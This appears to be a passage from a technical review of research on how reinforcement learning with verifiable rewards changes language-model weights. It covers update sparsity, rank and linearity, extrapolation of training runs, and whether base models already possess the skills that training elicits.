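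Their training experiments are better evidence. Using only the base model, they selected half the weights as principal, then trained either that half or the other half of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Training only the principal half did worst. Training the non-principal weights together with the small weights, about 70 per cent of the model in total, closely followed full training and reached similar accuracy. So many of the weights that don't need training can be identified before training starts, though the 70 per cent that was trained is much larger than the subnetworks that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

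PiSSA, a form of LoRA that starts from the main directions of the weight matrices, gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA at ranks 8, 32 and 64. At high learning rates, its training often collapsed earlier.

This finding is compatible with TinyLoRA, which achieves large gains by changing weights only along their main directions. Zhu and colleagues describe where training moves the weights when all of them are free to change, which does not rule out useful updates along the main directions. A strong response to small changes in those directions may help an adapter with only 13 numbers, while making it risky to train thousands of numbers along them at a high learning rate. A direct test would build the same tiny adapter from each matrix's smallest singular directions and compare the scores.

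### Few changed weights, many bits

A list of which weights changed can take billions of bits. For a model with 7 billion weights, of which 10 per cent changed, the simplest efficient code needs

$$\log_2\binom{7\times10^9}{7\times10^8} \approx 7\times10^9 \times H(0.1) \approx 3.3\times10^9 \text{ bits}$$

where $H$ is the same entropy function as for right-or-wrong verdicts. This is about 410 megabytes, and it gives only the positions. If every changed weight moved to a neighbouring bf16 value, recording whether it went up or down would take another 0.7 billion bits. Recording full 16-bit values would take 11.2 billion. By comparison, the rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire run could supply at most 5.3 million bits.

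The subnetwork experiment depends on a list of the weights that the first run changed. Identifying the 20 per cent of weights that PRIME changed in a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 5 billion bits, so the second run started with far more information from the first than any checker could have supplied.

Miahi and Belilovsky used the sparsity of the weight changes to send only the changed bf16 values to the machines that generate rollouts. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the compressed transfers averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for all the weights. That is still about 860 million bits per transfer, and each transfer covers at most eight training steps.

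A better code could use the base model to predict which weights are likely to change, since small weights change more often and separate runs change overlapping sets of weights. Even if it ruled out half the weights, locating the 700 million changes among the rest would still take about 2.5 billion bits.

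## How far and in what direction the weights move

Two updates can change the same number of weights but differ in direction and distance. Several studies since October 2025 report that RLVR moves each weight matrix in one especially useful direction at a fairly steady rate. The distance is only about a thousandth of the size of the weights, but a small change in the right direction can affect a model's output far more than a random change of the same size.

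### One component per matrix

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, started from fully trained models and worked backwards. They subtracted the base weights to get the change $\Delta W$ in each matrix, and used the singular value decomposition to split it into rank-one components. They then kept only the largest component, enlarged it until its norm equalled that of the whole change, and added it to the base model:

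$$W' = W + \|\Delta W\|\,u_1v_1^\top$$

Here $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the output and input directions of the largest component. On average, the resulting models were 99.17 per cent as accurate as the fully trained ones. They could have kept a smaller share of the improvement from training, because this figure compares total accuracy. The method also worked for a 4-billion-parameter model that learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself. The fully trained model won 65 per cent of its games against another language model, and the version with one component per matrix won 62 per cent.

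This result is stronger than the success of rank-1 LoRA because training could use every direction, and the researchers cut the update down to one component only afterwards. But it depends on enlarging that component. In models trained with DAPO, the largest component had on average only 19.3 per cent of the norm of the whole change, so Cai and colleagues enlarged it about fivefold. Accuracy rose with the size of the component and levelled off at about 70 per cent of the full norm, which is still more than three times the component's original size. Some other large components also improved reasoning when tested alone, though by less. One amplified direction can therefore replace the whole update, but at its original size it probably produces only part of the gain.

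Cai and colleagues found no such dominant component after SFT and concluded that having one is characteristic of reinforcement learning. The table shows their results for five kinds of training. The last column gives the MATH-500 accuracy with one component per matrix, as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Training | Average norm of the update | Largest component's share of the norm | Relative accuracy |
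|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% |
| Distillation on the model's own rollouts | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on a teacher's solutions | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

Relative accuracy falls steadily as the norm of the update rises, so another possible explanation is that enlarging the update breaks the model. For SFT, the enlargement puts a change about a thousand times as large as the whole DAPO update into a single direction per matrix. A model with 2.5 per cent of the trained model's accuracy seems more likely to be broken than to have merely lost the benefit of training. But enlargement can't be the full explanation, because the SFT model still reached only 47 per cent with 90 per cent of the components, which need little enlarging.

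### One large component and thousands of small ones

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates have nearly full rank. The useful part of an update could still lie along a single direction, because rank counts every nonzero component, however small.

For example, suppose the update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has a norm of 1. Its largest component has a size of 0.193, and the other 4,095 are equal, with a size of about 0.015 each. The largest is nearly 13 times as big as any other, but because sizes combine as squares, it makes up less than 4 per cent of the total squared size. The update has full rank, and its effective rank is about 3,500 by the formula that Kazakov and Javat used.

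Real updates have a similar shape. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found one large singular value in almost every matrix, followed by a long, slowly declining tail that contains most of the squared size. They note that the gradient from a single token is a rank-one matrix, and argue that this supports the dominance of one component. But a sum of many different rank-one matrices can have any rank. The argument also applies to SFT, and it explains the many small components better than the one large one.

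Keeping only the largest components of the update also shortens its description. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, these components take up about 43 million bits, as much as a rank-1 adapter, while a list of changed weights can take billions.

### What the discarded components do

Ye and colleagues tested whether the smaller components matter during training by repeatedly removing them. Every 10 steps of GRPO, they computed each weight matrix's total change from the base model, kept only the largest component of that change, and resumed training from the result. They called this periodic rank-1 substitution and tested it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown.

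The models earned clearly lower rewards during training than with ordinary GRPO, but their test accuracy was only slightly lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller components mostly help the model earn rewards on its training problems, a form of overfitting. But training reward and test accuracy could also diverge without overfitting if the training and test problems were not equally hard, or if the model answered them under different sampling settings.

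The substitution also lowered scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety. Because replacing weights every 10 steps might itself cause damage, Ye and colleagues also removed the smaller components once from models that had finished training. The table shows the results for one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-R1, in per cent. The first row shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently its starting model.

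| Model | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 74.3 | 77.4 |
| Largest components only | 74.6 | 71.2 | 73.2 |

Ye and colleagues say the smaller components preserve the model's other abilities. However, the cut-down model does worse than the model did before reinforcement learning, so it has lost abilities the model already had. Either the smaller components compensate for harm that the largest one causes, or enlarging the largest one causes the harm. Adding the largest component at its original size would help distinguish these explanations.

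### Nearly straight paths

The weights also move in fairly straight lines during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's value across checkpoints saved during RLVR training. They measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 if the weight moves exactly along the line and 0 if the line explains none of its movement. More than 70 per cent of the weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. For SFT on the same base model, the values centred on about 0.4.

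A random walk with no overall direction has an average $R^2$ of about 0.44 against time, so the SFT weights followed a straight line no better than a random walk would. The RLVR weights drifted more steadily. The log-probabilities of individual tokens also changed almost linearly.

This pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, replaced Adam with a simpler optimizer, or skipped SFT before reinforcement learning. Like Morris and colleagues, they argue that because the reward is so noisy, only patterns that recur in many successful rollouts push the weights in a consistent direction.

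Their mathematical argument shows that, while the weights stay close to the base model, the GRPO gradient is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;v_R$$

where $p$ is the model's success rate and $v_R$ is the average gradient of the log-probability of successful rollouts at the start of training. The direction $v_R$ is fixed, and the factor in front only varies between 0.5 and 2 as the success rate goes from 20 to 80 per cent.

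To test the explanation, they added noise to SFT. This raised the median $R^2$ from 0.43 to at most 0.58, and too much noise lowered it again. Noise can therefore make the path straighter, but in this experiment it accounted for less than half of the difference between SFT and RLVR.

### Extrapolating a training run

If the weights keep moving in the same direction, researchers can skip some of the training. Given the weights at two steps $t_0$ and $t_1$, Wang and colleagues predict those at a later step $t$ as

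$$W_t = W_{t_0} + \frac{t-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\,(W_{t_1}-W_{t_0})$$

When they extrapolated from the first 300 steps, AIME 2024 accuracy peaked at about step 900 and then fell, because errors in the estimated direction grow with distance. To correct these errors, they alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated ones. The model then passed 38 per cent after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training, a 6.1-fold reduction. With a schedule that alternated 100 steps of each, the reduction in real steps needed to reach 40 per cent was only 1.6-fold. Accuracy rises slowly late in training, so a small change in the target has a large effect on the reduction.

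AlphaRL, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, extrapolates only the largest component of each matrix. Starting from 40 per cent of the training steps, it closed 99 per cent of the remaining gap in average accuracy to the fully trained model when the training algorithm was DAPO, 66 per cent with GRPO and 47 per cent with RLOO. The method relates the weights to accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's, which developers wouldn't know until training was over, so this isn't a pure forecast.

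*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "rank-1" to describe how each matrix's change develops over training, not the rank of the change itself. The researchers flattened each matrix's change at every saved step into a list of numbers, stacked the lists, and found the single list $v$ that best described them all. The change at step $t$ is then approximately $c_t v$, where $c_t$ is a single number that grows almost linearly. But $v$ contains as many numbers as the original matrix and can have full rank when arranged as a matrix again, so an update that is rank-1 in this sense may still have no short description.

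They fitted a line to $c_t$ over the first 15 to 20 per cent of a 500-step run, then extended the line. The table shows percentage accuracy on the MATH test set. The last column shows results for a much longer extrapolation, from the first 50 steps to step 1,000.

| Model | Untrained | Full training | Extrapolated from 15–20% | From step 50 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 66.3 |
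| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 22.7 |

Observing more training steps didn't always improve the prediction. For Qwen3-4B-Base, extrapolating to step 1,000 from 125 steps instead of 50 lowered accuracy from 78.3 to 50.9 per cent, below that of the untrained model. The best number of steps to observe differs between models, and developers have to find it by testing. All the experiments use Qwen models and mathematics. Wei and colleagues also cite another team that argues the main direction need not change linearly.

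The straightness of $c_t$ is weaker evidence of a real trend than it seems. Wei and colleagues report an $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices, and in one example the main direction accounts for 81 per cent of the variance among the top five directions. A random walk in a space with millions of dimensions would give about 0.96 and 84 per cent, because this method picks out whatever direction the walk happened to take. The accuracy of the extrapolated models is better evidence, since extending random noise would probably not improve a model.

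### Distance and leverage

To measure how far training moves a model, Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, uses relative displacement, the norm of the whole update divided by the norm of the starting weights:

$$D = \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|\theta_0\|}$$

The effect on the output depends on direction as well as distance. As before, the KL divergence that a small update causes is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information. Shiromani compares this with the effect of random changes $R$ of the same size from the same starting weights, and calls the ratio leverage:

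$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^\top F\Delta}{\mathbb{E}[R^\top F R]}, \qquad \|R\|=\|\Delta\|$$

If a model had 1,000 weights and its output responded to movement in only one direction, a random change would have, on average, a thousandth of its squared length in that direction. An update entirely along that direction would therefore have a leverage of 1,000. A random change would have to be about 32 times as long (the square root of 1,000) to have the same effect.

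The table compares released versions of Olmo-3-7B, each with the version before it. Shiromani measured leverage on a mixture of web, chat, mathematics and programming text. The last column is leverage times squared displacement, a rough measure of the total effect on the output.

| Training stage | Relative displacement | Leverage | Leverage × displacement² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last part of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 | 0.11–0.14 |
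| SFT | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 | 0.12–0.15 |
| RLVR from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 | 0.0006–0.0011 |
| DPO | 0.04–0.09% | 3,304–6,165 | 0.0005–0.0048 |
| RLVR after DPO | 0.08–0.11% | 410–665 | 0.0003–0.0008 |

DPO also has high leverage, and on Olmo-3 its leverage is higher than RLVR's. DPO's leverage was 22,570 on Tülu 3 but only 378 on Zephyr. A leverage near 1 means that the model's output changes about as much as it would after a random weight change of the same size. Pretraining can have a leverage near 1 and still teach the model. Shiromani suggests that over tens of thousands of pretraining steps, the noise in the gradients spreads evenly over all directions and comes to account for most of the distance the weights move.

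Distance also accounts for much of the contrast between SFT and RLVR. When Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT at a low learning rate, leverage fell from 267 to 35 as the model moved further from its starting point. With GRPO, leverage stayed between 200 and 320. At equal distance, the released RLVR updates had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of an SFT run on Qwen2.5-7B. This compares different models, but the gap is much smaller than the roughly hundredfold gap in the table.

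The effect of RLVR's weight changes depends mostly on how they combine. Shiromani kept the size of every weight's change but chose its sign at random. For RLVR started from the base model, this made the effect 354 to 1,226 times smaller. A list of which weights changed and by how much would therefore omit most of what produces the effect if it left out the signs.

The exact set of changed weights matters much less. In a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, Shiromani discarded a random 90 per cent of the changes from RLVR and multiplied the rest by 10. The KL divergence between the resulting model and the fully trained one was only 2 per cent of the divergence that RLVR had produced. Discarding 99 per cent of the changes raised this to 22 per cent.

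### Total effect on the output

By the rough measure in the table, SFT changed Olmo-3's output about 100 to 240 times as much as RLVR from the base model did. Based on squared displacement alone, the ratio would be between about 10,000 and 64,000. RLVR's higher leverage offsets much, but far from all, of the difference in distance.

This comparison relies on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the formula for small updates still holds when SFT moves the weights by 15 per cent. Of six updates that Shiromani checked at full size, the two largest had 1.2 to 2.1 times the KL divergence that the formula predicts. An error of that size would not close a hundredfold gap, and if the formula also underestimates the KL divergence for SFT on Olmo-3, the gap would be wider. But Shiromani's checks do not show how far off the formula is for the updates compared here.

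The second assumption is that random changes have the same effect at every starting point. Leverage is measured relative to random changes, so a value of 500 means a larger absolute effect in a sensitive model than in a robust one. Sensitivity changes during training. Random changes to OLMo-2-1B had 1.68 times as much effect after DPO as before it. Such differences matter most when comparing stages far apart in training, such as pretraining and the final RLVR stage. Two updates that start from the same weights share a baseline.

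The choice of text also changes the result. The leverage of Olmo-3's mathematics RLVR run was 710 on the mixed text but 4,356 on a short sample of mathematics. On the mixed text, its estimated effect was about a hundredth of the effect of SFT for the reasoning version of Olmo-3, compared with about a twentieth on the mathematics sample.

That mathematics run moved the weights by 0.127 per cent. With a leverage of 710, it had the same estimated effect on the mixed text as a random change of about 3.4 per cent, nearly 27 times as large. A small weight change therefore does not imply a small change in behaviour. A small average change in token probabilities can also matter a lot if it is concentrated on the few tokens that determine whether a solution succeeds.

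## Whether the base model could already do it

If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning may only have to make successful attempts more common. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that base models given hundreds of attempts solve at least as many problems as their RLVR-trained versions. Other researchers, working on very different tasks, have trained models to solve problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

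### Hundreds of attempts per problem

Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, and from versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. The trained models did better on a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on the mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model's solve rate with 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model's. Results were similar for programming and for mathematics with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

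The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows percentage scores on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
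| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the model solved fewer of them in 256 attempts than before. This can happen when training improves some problems at the expense of others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises the first to 100 per cent and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 50 per cent, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

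The loss of coverage in the table is small and varies with the algorithm. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 per cent, against 69.1 for the base model. The lack of any clear gain is more informative. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

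Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, offer an explanation for the narrowing. When training takes a small step on rollout $y$ for problem $x$, the log-probability of a solution $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ the advantage. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, reinforcing a correct $y$ makes a correct $y'$ less likely. The model then samples $y'$ less often, so training has fewer chances to restore it. In their runs, pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. But when they trained only on problems that the model rarely solved, and penalised it for losing earlier behaviour, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's pass@k at large $k$ rose throughout training. The narrowing therefore seems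 to come from the usual recipe and not from reinforcement learning as such.

### Lucky guesses and likely text

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries, so a model could in principle get a high pass@1024 without doing any mathematics. Guessing also helps models trained with reinforcement learning, but probably less, because their answers vary less.

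Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that the models solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model then had at least one sound solution for five of six hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Programming problems provide a further check because a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

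These checks make pure guessing an unlikely explanation, though they depend on what the reader accepts as sound reasoning. One solution that the researchers print as correct concerns the possessions of 900 residents of a town. The base model reaches the right final equation but makes two arithmetic errors in solving it. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 for a sum that should be 905. The errors happen to cancel, so the model gets the right answer, 73.

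The study's other evidence is that the base model assigns high probability to text written by the trained model. The measure is perplexity:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity averages over all $T$ tokens, so it can hide large changes in a few decisive tokens. If the probability of ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the model becomes about $10^{17}$ times less likely to write that solution, but the perplexity rises by only 4 per cent. Yue and colleagues also made the perplexity comparison on only two AIME problems.

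Pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained by SFT on R1's written solutions, beat its base model at every $k$ tested. The evidence therefore supports the claim that, on standard mathematics benchmarks and in runs of a few hundred steps, RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

### Borrowing 4 per cent of the tokens

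In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the gain from RLVR by changing how the base model generates text. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 460 steps with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, sampling 16 answers of up to 8,192 tokens per problem. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. About 12 per cent of the base model's responses had no final answer, but this explains little of the gain. If those responses had been correct as often as the rest, the base model would have scored about 11.4 per cent.

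The researchers first tried sharpening the base model's distribution with power sampling, a method from Karan and Du. It raises the probability of each complete response to the fourth power, so that a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical, so the program approximates it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and accepting or rejecting each change. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the score from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 for the trained model. On the 120 AIME problems it averaged 10.9 per cent, below the 11.7 per cent from greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token each time. It also nearly doubled the share of AIME responses without an answer, to 22.4 per cent, so a better sampler or a longer response limit might do more.

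In the next experiment, both models receive the same text at each step. Let $b_t$ be the base model's most likely next token and $r_t$ the trained model's. The program writes $r_t$ if the two differ and otherwise samples the next token from the base model as usual. The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, and pass@1 rose to 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain from training (95 per cent confidence interval 77 to 109). On MATH-500, the same method recovered 107 per cent of the gain for this pair of models, 89 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 87 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B.

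All these hybrid responses to the AIME problems began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. The researchers therefore tested the opening by itself, along with several fixed rules.

| How the base model generates its answer | AIME pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0% | 0% |
| Forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then its own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
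| Trained model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Forced to write "Wait" at certain section headings | 4.5% | −59% |

The 35 per cent is a rough figure, because forcing "Alright, I" gave a score of only 11.6 per cent and the base model's score varied between 8.2 and 10.3 per cent from run to run. The tokens borrowed after the opening add another 5.2 points, which is a firmer result.

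Zhang and colleagues examined the borrowed tokens in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6 per cent were openings or words of reflection such as "Wait". In one response, the trained model inserted "Wait" after a total of 809, and the base model then checked for double counting. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made results worse, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well.

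The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety. The next table gives percentage scores from a separate, larger run on the same problems.

| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

As in the work by Yue and colleagues, the trained model's lead disappears at large $k$. At pass@256, the hybrid's six-point lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Choosing at random between the base and trained models for each whole response, in proportions that match the hybrid's pass@1, gave a pass@256 of only 61.5 per cent. The trained model's token choices therefore help more than its own pass@256 suggests, because the variety it lost in training offsets part of their benefit.

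### Few tokens, many bits

The trained model has to run at every step of the hybrid, including the 96 per cent where it changes nothing. Hybrid responses average 6,217 tokens, of which the trained model supplies about 250. Listing those positions would take about 1,500 bits, without specifying the tokens themselves, and the list wouldn't help with the next response. To handle new problems, a decoder needs the trained model or some other program that makes equivalent choices. The experiment doesn't measure how short that program could be.

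The opening is an exception because the same word works for every problem. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes about 17 bits.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to find the positions where the two models' predictions differ sharply, using signs of the base model's uncertainty, such as a small gap between its top two candidate tokens. Given one such position and one where the predictions don't differ sharply, it ranked them correctly 97 to 98 per cent of the time. The base model's uncertainty therefore marks most of the places where training made a difference. Choosing the token there is harder, as the lower score for the base model's top token shows.

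A low rate of disagreement doesn't show that the base model already had the ability. Grammar and the preceding calculation leave little choice for most tokens, so two models can agree on 96 per cent of them even if one has an ability the other lacks. Each token taken from the trained model also affects what the base model writes afterwards. The hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost as long as the trained model's.

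Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team ran a similar experiment on AIME 2024 with three other pairs of models, in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026). The base model samples a token $y_t$, and the program replaces it with one sampled from the trained model if

$$\Delta\log p = \log\pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

is below a threshold, meaning that training has made the token much less likely. Replacing about 10 per cent of tokens this way matched the trained model's accuracy. Selecting positions by the base model's uncertainty, or by the overall difference between the two sets of probabilities, required more replacements. The 10 per cent is not directly comparable with the 4 per cent in the other study, because the selection rules differ, but this rule also has to consult both models at every step.

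The same team found that rare tokens matter during training. For a token with probability $\pi$, the gradient with respect to the model's token scores is proportional to $1-\pi$, so, other things equal, the gradient for a token at 1 per cent is about 99 times as large as for one at 99 per cent. Even mildly filtering the least likely tokens out of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rollouts substantially reduced the gain from training. Training seems to need tokens that the base model seldom writes. This is compatible with elicitation, but a chain of several rare tokens may lead to a solution that the base model would practically never reach.

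### Steering the base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has. They sorted sentences from trained models' solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the solutions, while the trained model determined which vector to add and when.

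Steering the base model on only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens recovered, on average, 76 per cent of the gain for four models trained with reinforcement learning. For four models trained by supervised fine-tuning on R1's solutions, it recovered 11 per cent. Random vectors made the base model worse, and choosing the category at random recovered at most 28 per cent, so both the vectors and the choice between them matter.

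The average overstates how much steering recovered for the larger models. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning, steering recovered between 49 and 60 per cent of the gain on MATH-500 and on a second set of MATH problems. Part of the gain may also come from something other than better reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5 per cent on GSM8K, slightly below the 7-billion one, which suggests that the larger model often failed to give a proper answer. Because the researchers trained the vectors to predict the trained model's next token, the vectors can also contain some of what that model learned.

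A base model may also represent a kind of reasoning step without being able to use it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector, computed from a base model's activations, that makes the corresponding reasoning model backtrack but does not have this effect on the base model. In this case, training did more than teach the model when to use an ability it already had.

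### A task the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a problem that could not have appeared in pretraining data. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and generated new puzzles. In one family, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

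Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO also failed, because it had no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed. Training stalled after about 100 steps, with hardly any fully correct programs. They then switched to a right-or-wrong reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100 per cent. The final model solved the whole family of test puzzles.

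This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model from no measurable success to mastery. It doesn't show that right-or-wrong verdicts alone are enough, because training without partial credit failed. Across the study's wider set of programming tasks, trained models handled harder versions of a task and some new combinations, but mostly failed when a problem required a different approach.

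A score of zero in 128 attempts can also conceal a small chance of success. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) proposes that the outcome depends on how many groups of rollouts are likely to contain a success. With $N$ groups of $G$ rollouts and a success rate of $p$, the expected number is

$$N\big(1-(1-p)^G\big)\approx NGp$$

Sun and colleagues used 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, so 550 steps contain 26,400 groups of rollouts. With a starting success rate of one in 100,000, about four groups would contain a success, and with a rate of one in ten million, almost certainly none would. A test with 128 attempts on each of 100 problems would usually find no successes at either rate. In the 2026 paper's small artificial world, GRPO strengthened existing habits when the expected number of successful groups was below a threshold, and discovered a new action when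 it was above. The researchers have not tested the threshold in a full-sized language model, and their fit did not extend to model sizes they had not used.

Prolonged training is another way to accumulate rare successes. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that ProRL, which trained a model for more than 2,000 steps, extended what the model could solve. According to Sun and colleagues, the gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles of letters arranged in two dimensions. ProRL used a large and varied collection of problems, so it is hard to tell whether the length of training or the choice of tasks produced the new successes.

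### Combining old skills

A new ability can also be a combination of existing ones. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model that can compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ separately can learn through reinforcement learning to compute $f(g(x))$. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this kind of combination with chains of algebra problems over a finite field, where each problem uses the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems produced large gains if the model had already seen two-part chains in supervised fine-tuning, but none otherwise, even though the model could do the individual steps.

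*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs solved 69.4 per cent, while one trained on single problems solved 40.3 per cent. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent. The models trained on single problems already solved many of these chains, so the paired training improved an existing ability to combine skills.

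In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used the arithmetic puzzle Countdown to study the structure of combined skills. Expressions in the puzzle can be balanced, like $(a+b)\times(c-d)$, or nested on the right, like $a-(b\times(c+d))$. Trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and used expression shapes that were new to them. They mastered balanced shapes first and remained weak on right-nested ones.

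Training a model on separate skills often fails to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69 per cent on each, but almost always failed on problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks works better, because it also improves the individual skills.

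### Task, training length and definition

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different tasks. AIME and MATH resemble material from pretraining, and base models solve most of their problems within a few hundred attempts, which leaves little room to show a new ability. An invented programming language leaves far more room, but training on a new task doesn't always produce a new ability, as *OMEGA* and the failed GRPO run on Manufactoria show. Training also needs some success to reinforce, which can come from partial credit, worked examples or a low but nonzero initial success rate.

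The effect of training length is less clear. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 rollouts, and Sun and colleagues used about 420,000 in their first 550 steps, so the number of rollouts does not explain why only one of these runs produced a new skill. Stopping early can mean missing a new skill, since a run on Manufactoria that ended after 400 steps would have looked like a failure. But on ordinary mathematics, longer training with the usual recipe reduced pass@256, and extra steps alone are unlikely to reverse that.

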